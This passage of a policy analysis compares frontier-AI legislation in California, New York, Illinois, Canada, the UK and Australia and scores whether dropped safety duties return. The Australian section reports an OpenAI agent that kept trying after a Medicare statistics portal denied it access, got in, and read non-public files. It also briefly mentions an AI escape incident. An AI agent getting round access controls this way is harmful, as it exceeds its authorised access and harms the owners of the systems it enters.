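- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- replaced the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers with yearly advice to the legislature

The last two cuts made it harder for the law to keep up with events. Because of the fourth, an escape like the one in July 2026 can fall outside the reporting duty.

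Newsom signed SB 53 even though it did not address his main published objection to SB 1047, which he had vetoed. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a test of company revenue, so it selects developers by size at least as much as SB 1047 did. CalChamber and two technology trade groups pointed this out in a joint letter to legislators, quoting the experts' own warning that revenue thresholds could miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

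The new law better answered his other objections, since the experts' report supplied evidence and lighter duties made it matter less that the law applied to every function of a large model. But the concessions match the 2024 business complaints about penalties and impossible promises more closely than they match the veto message. Anyone trying to predict a successor bill should therefore read the opponents' letters as well as the veto message. Cameron's theory of vetoes assumes that sponsors learn what the executive will accept, and here they seem to have learned much of it from the bill's opponents.

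Anthropic changed its position most clearly. In August 2024 it told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. In 2025 it supported SB 53 in a letter that criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. A company's support means less when a law requires what the company already does, although such a law does stop competitors from quietly abandoning the practice.

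CalChamber, which had opposed SB 1047 and welcomed its veto, softened its position on SB 53 to "oppose unless amended." The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the late amendments, so the list could overstate the opposition. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was not among SB 53's registered supporters.

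### Whether the dropped duties come back

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If sponsors accept a weak law planning to strengthen it later, the duties left out of SB 53 should start to reappear, in California or in states that copy the law.

New York came close to enacting one of them in 2025. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the legislature passed in June would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It would also have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. According to the California committee's analysis, the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on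 1 January 2027, follows SB 53's wording closely. It drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but keeps the 72-hour deadline and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Illinois has gone further on audits by enacting SB 315, which requires independent audits every year. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the summer draft of its SB 53 had the same requirement. But annual audits aren't tied to releases, so a developer can still release a model months before its next audit.

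California has passed laws on AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. The 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body with state approval certified their models. It stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May. Critics disliked the protection from lawsuits. Newsom signed a revised version on 9 September 2026, together with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

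Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires developers to get an audit in order to do business in the state. AB 1405 regulates people who audit the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the state, keep their reports for at least ten years and avoid judging their own earlier work. They may not audit a subject they were materially responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates "independent verification organizations". An audit can also help a company limit its legal liability, so part of the original bargain survived.

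According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both.

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. It also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and requiring a "kill switch" that the government would verify. Both ideas go beyond SB 53, and the kill switch resembles the shutdown duty in SB 1047. But the order only seeks recommendations on them, and Newsom's successor can cancel it after he leaves office in January 2027.

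| Duty in the vetoed SB 1047 | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits | Required in Illinois; California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Required in New York from January 2027 |
| Shutdown capability | Under study in California |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Passed by New York's legislature, then removed by amendment |
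| Fines in proportion to computing costs | Not in California's or New York's law |

So far, dropped duties have returned one at a time, mostly in other states. The audits and the shorter deadline came back within about two years of SB 1047's veto. The ban on risky releases, the bill's main duty, came back once and failed again. It would also cost a developer the most, since an audit or a report rarely stops a product from going on sale.

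Two years is a short test, given that Congress took 24 years to end the automatic approval of new drugs. Federal preemption could also end the test early.

### How to score a returned text

A score makes it harder to call a proposal "back" because its sponsor or title is familiar. The procedure uses the four questions that identify a proposal:

1. Take the last version of the rejected text and the latest version of its successor. Keep the rejected proposal's first draft for comparison, because the sponsor may have made concessions before the rejection.
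2. Answer the four questions for both texts, using the operative clauses. Titles, press releases and legislative summaries often leave out exceptions.
3. Give the successor two points for each answer that is at least as strict as before, one point if it is weaker, and none if the requirement has gone.
4. Decide separately whether the main duty survives. If it doesn't, the successor is a weaker substitute or a new proposal, whatever its score.
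5. List any duties that the successor adds, since the score leaves them out.

SB 1047 did not require anyone to submit a model to the state, so for this case "submit" has to mean handing over the documents and test results that the law called for. SB 53 then scores as follows against the vetoed text:

| Question | Vetoed SB 1047 | SB 53 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit? | Any developer of a covered model | Mainly developers with revenue over $500 million | 1 |
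| When? | Before training, after release and every year | Before or at release, with regular summaries on internal use | 1 |
| To whom? | Independent auditor and attorney general; redacted copies to the public | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | 1 |
| What happens if the model fails? | Release is unlawful; the state can sue | No consequence in the law itself | 0 |

The total is three points out of eight, and the main duty has gone. SB 53 is therefore a weaker substitute for SB 1047.

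Another scorer could reasonably give a point for the last question, which would raise the total to four. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company whose framework rules out releasing a dangerous model could be fined for releasing one. This requirement would not restore the main duty, because the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

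The score is coarse. SB 53 also gets three points when compared with the February 2024 bill, although the August amendments had already weakened SB 1047 in several ways. The score also measures how similar two texts are, not how strict they are. Trump's order of June 2026, which cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and otherwise hardly changed the May draft, would get seven points out of eight, but neither the order nor the draft requires anything of developers.

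### Two readings of the result

On a favourable reading, Wiener and Newsom kept the parts of SB 1047 that officials could enforce in 2025. "Unreasonable risk" had no agreed test, so a developer could have learned what it meant only when the attorney general sued. The legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were too inconsistent, and compulsory reports give officials something to compare before they write stricter rules. The legislature also wrote that new legislation might become necessary as smaller companies caught up.

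Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the narrower law as a blueprint for other states, and New York later borrowed much of its wording. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 became law, and it has bound the largest developers since January 2026.

The unfavourable reading of SB 53 rests on its lack of a ban on release. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but SB 53 leaves that decision to the companies, and no outsider has to check whether their published accounts are accurate. Anthropic's statement that the law formalises existing practice supports this reading, as does the incident clause, which probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A light law may also make a stronger one harder to pass, because opponents can point out that California already has a law on frontier models.

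Both readings fit the text but lead to different forecasts. On the favourable reading, legislators will add duties as evidence accumulates, and the laws on auditors modestly support this. On the unfavourable one, they will add no duty that can delay a release, and so far neither California nor New York has added one. California's register of auditors will provide a clearer test. Once it opens, the legislature could make audits compulsory with a short amendment to SB 53. If it hasn't done so within a year or two, a lack of qualified auditors will no longer explain why.

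## Test the conditions in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

Scott Wiener had to write a bill that California's governor would sign. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have no comparable veto and no 60-vote threshold like the US Senate's. Government ministers normally lead the largest party in parliament and decide which bills get time for debate, so they can usually pass the bills they want and keep those they oppose from reaching a final vote. They sometimes need other parties' votes, as Canada's minority government did when it proposed AI rules in 2022 and Australia's government does in the Senate.

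All three governments promised or proposed binding AI rules between 2022 and 2024, then let them drop. They have since faced the same new models, mostly from American companies. By December 2026, only Australia's ministers had said they would legislate for frontier models.

### Canada

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks, keep records, and tell the minister about serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit of a company suspected of breaking the rules, or the withdrawal of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Critics objected that the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments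 covering general-purpose models, whose developers would have had to assess and test them before release.

Developers would have done that testing themselves, and no official would have examined a model first. The act would therefore have required more than publishing a safety plan, but it would not have made review mandatory.

The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced he would resign and ended the parliamentary session, causing every unfinished government bill to lapse. Mark Carney succeeded him and won an election that April. His government could have reintroduced the same text but chose not to. Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon said the country had put too much weight on warnings and regulation.

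Carney's government has since proposed regulating a different danger. On 10 June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*), which would make chatbot companies act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). In September Solomon promised a regulator with real powers (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). The bill deals with chatbot conversations after release, so it is a new proposal rather than a revival of the 2022 act.

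Canada had a shocking event to respond to in February 2026, when an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. Rules on chatbots and crisis protocols address that failure, whereas examining the model before release would probably have made no difference. This is consistent with Birkland's findings on disasters.

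Carney and Solomon have preferred to address frontier models through international agreements. In November Canada signed a non-binding, French-led declaration on sharing information and giving early warning of serious incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told reporters that voluntary standards had already failed the families in Tumbler Ridge (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Around the same time, hackers got into a federal online system for export controls, affecting at least 4,600 people and organisations. Solomon spoke of AI-enabled attacks and said on 3 December that a global AI safety board had become more urgent. He would not say whether the board was certain to be created (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

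The government's spending is further evidence of this. Solomon gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute $2 million for research on cyber defence, while the government plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) also lists $150 million for LawZero, a Montréal organisation that works on safe AI, so safety has received more than the institute's grant. But owning part of a leading domestic developer would give the government another reason to move slowly on rules that would bind the company.

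### The United Kingdom

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer words. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Developers would have had to hand over their models to the government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). Of the three countries' proposals, only this one clearly amounted to mandatory review.

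Ministers never published the bill. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and in June that they now wanted a broader bill, which would take at least another year. In March 2026 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told Parliament that "there is no bill at the moment". According to Mondaq, the government wanted lighter rules than the EU's to compete on AI adoption. The government never announced that it had dropped the promise, but after two years without a published text, there is little practical difference between postponing the bill and rejecting it.

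In 2024 the Conservative backbench peer Chris Holmes took a short bill to create an AI authority through the House of Lords, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. He reintroduced it in March 2025. Without government support, it had no realistic route through the Commons.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but the governing party did not change. A government update on AI of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), ministers were still struggling in October to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

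That month the government did take one step towards compulsion, with little publicity. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause could revive the main duty of the abandoned bill, though only as an optional power. Officials could demand a model, but developers would not have to submit one before every release, and a cautious minister might never use the power.

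*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

The committee's proposed bill would be stricter than the one Labour promised. A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers would need independently scrutinised safety assessments before deploying high-risk systems. The committee can recommend the bill but cannot schedule it in Parliament.

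Burnham's position changed at the end of November. On 28 November the Department for Work and Pensions said a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had already warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The AI Security Institute also sent Burnham a letter about growing risks. On 30 November he told senior MPs that the world was close to a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself with little human involvement.

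He announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair, and a plan for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists independent checks on developers as one of his four principles. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but he announced no duty to accept it.

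The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". That may be right, but the two came within days of each other, and the attack was still under investigation. If Burnham's new interest leads to a bill, it will be hard to tell which of the two prompted it.

### Australia

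Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, published a plan for ten mandatory guardrails in September 2024. They would have applied to AI in high-risk settings, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) also proposed applying them to general-purpose models. According to Abbott's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), developers would have had to test their models, keep people in control of them, and let people challenge automated decisions. They would also have had to certify that they met the rules before putting a product on sale. The plan left open whether developers could certify themselves or would need a private assessor or a regulator to do it.

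The government consulted for a month and had published 275 submissions by 17 October 2024 (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, but Husic lost his place in the cabinet. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, then urged ministers to pause the guardrails. In December 2025 the government set them aside in its national AI plan, choosing to rely on existing laws, reviewed sector by sector.

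In Australia, a more capable model did not bring back the proposals for mandatory review. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the Department of Home Affairs told agencies in an advisory that frontier AI was creating a "vulnerability storm". It advised them to get the basics of security right and said they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). Ministers treated the threat as a problem for the people defending computers and placed no duty on the developers.

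On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that he would legislate national standards for AI. His *AI in Australia's interests* deals mostly with data centres' use of electricity and water and with artists' control over their work. It does not mention examining frontier models. But it set up an Office of AI to draft the standards and gave early 2027 as the date for the law.

### The Medicare incident

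In June an OpenAI agent that was collecting public health data broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal denied it access several times before it found a way in, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. The agent read non-public files and could write data to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

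OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* takes the September date from Australian reports. The defence minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email. Albanese made the incident public in late September.

Australian ministers had been drafting a law for two months, and they now expanded it. By 6 October their consultation on infrastructure standards covered the safety of frontier models (International Business Times, *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI, which also heard from Anthropic (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal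 breach*). On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice.

On 10 November the government announced six legal duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with new rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Each one matches a recommendation in the committee's letter, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

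The four questions that identify a proposal show how much of the 2024 plan has come back.

| Question | Guardrails of 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must submit? | Developers and users of AI in high-risk settings; developers of general-purpose models | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia; no threshold yet |
| When? | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Not stated |
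| To whom? | Left open: the developer itself, a private assessor or a regulator | Independent evaluators, with the AI Safety Institute doing the assessments |
| What happens if the model fails? | Not settled | Penalties for refusing evaluation; no announced power to block a release |

The new plan no longer covers hospitals, employers and other users of high-risk AI, but it goes further on frontier models because a developer could not examine itself. It doesn't say when evaluators must examine a model, and whether it brings back mandatory review depends on that. If evaluators may wait until a model is on sale, the plan will be a weaker substitute for examination before release. The committee's final report recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems, which would let them see a model long before release. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)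 adds that the report's 46 recommendations don't change the law. The licensing scheme among them is for data centres, so headlines about it could mislead anyone looking for licences for models.

The incident is the best explanation for the change, but Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said it had only confirmed the government's priorities. The bill's timetable partly supports him, because it barely changed. In July the government promised legislation for early 2027, and in November it still expected to introduce the bill then. But the July record contains no similar promise on frontier models. The American drug law of 1938 followed a similar course, with Congress responding to a disaster by adding a much stronger duty to a bill already under way.

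The harm was small. Albanese called its direct implications "minor", and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Charlton complained, according to The Insider, that OpenAI's report of the intrusion had been late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. The case therefore supports the duty to report incidents more directly than the duty to allow evaluation. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

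### The conditions compared

| Condition | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Present; no frontier bill | Present, and tested by the state's own institute; no frontier bill | Present; security advice to agencies |
| Accident or attack | Tumbler Ridge; export-control system | Work and pensions department | Medicare portal |
| New leader | Carney, 2025 | Burnham, July 2026 | None |
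| Company or US pressure | Heavy dependence on US trade; stake in Cohere | Bill reportedly delayed to stay in line with Washington | Copyright disputes; companies accepted incident reporting |
| Position in December 2026 | Act not revived; chatbot bill instead | Committee's bill not adopted; testing clause proposed | Government plan; no draft bill |

All three countries met the capability condition, but proposals for mandatory review did not come back in any of them. Britain is the strongest evidence that capability alone is not enough, because the government's own institute had tested Mythos and ministers did not have to rely on a company's claims. The same model put review on Washington's agenda within weeks.

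A change of leader did not bring a proposal back either. Carney's arrival made Canada's act less likely to return, and Burnham's government produced only the testing clause in its first four months. Australia's government dropped the guardrails and later reversed itself under the same prime minister, Albanese, who had been in office since 2022.

Of the three countries, only Australia has announced the return of mandatory review, and it did so after an accident. Canada had accidents too, but the Australian one differed in that a company's own agent did the damage, the victim was the government, and ministers were already preparing a law. In Canada the attackers were people, so officials could blame the criminals and improve their defences. The British attack came too late to judge its effect.

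American pressure is harder to measure, because governments seldom admit yielding to it. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and in August he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In 2024 about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, compared with about a twentieth of Australia's, so Australia had less to lose from tariffs. This difference fits the outcome, but three countries are too few to show that trade was the reason.

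Companies resisted less in Australia than they had in 2024, at least on reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. Evaluation may be harder to agree on, since companies will want to protect their models and trade secrets. Australia's main leverage is access to its market, but a developer that disliked the terms could release a model there late or not at all.

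Australian ministers expect to introduce their bill early in 2027, and the Senate could still amend it. British ministers normally answer a committee's report within two months, which would mean by mid-January. They could also announce a bill in the next King's Speech. Canada's government has set no date for legislation on frontier models.
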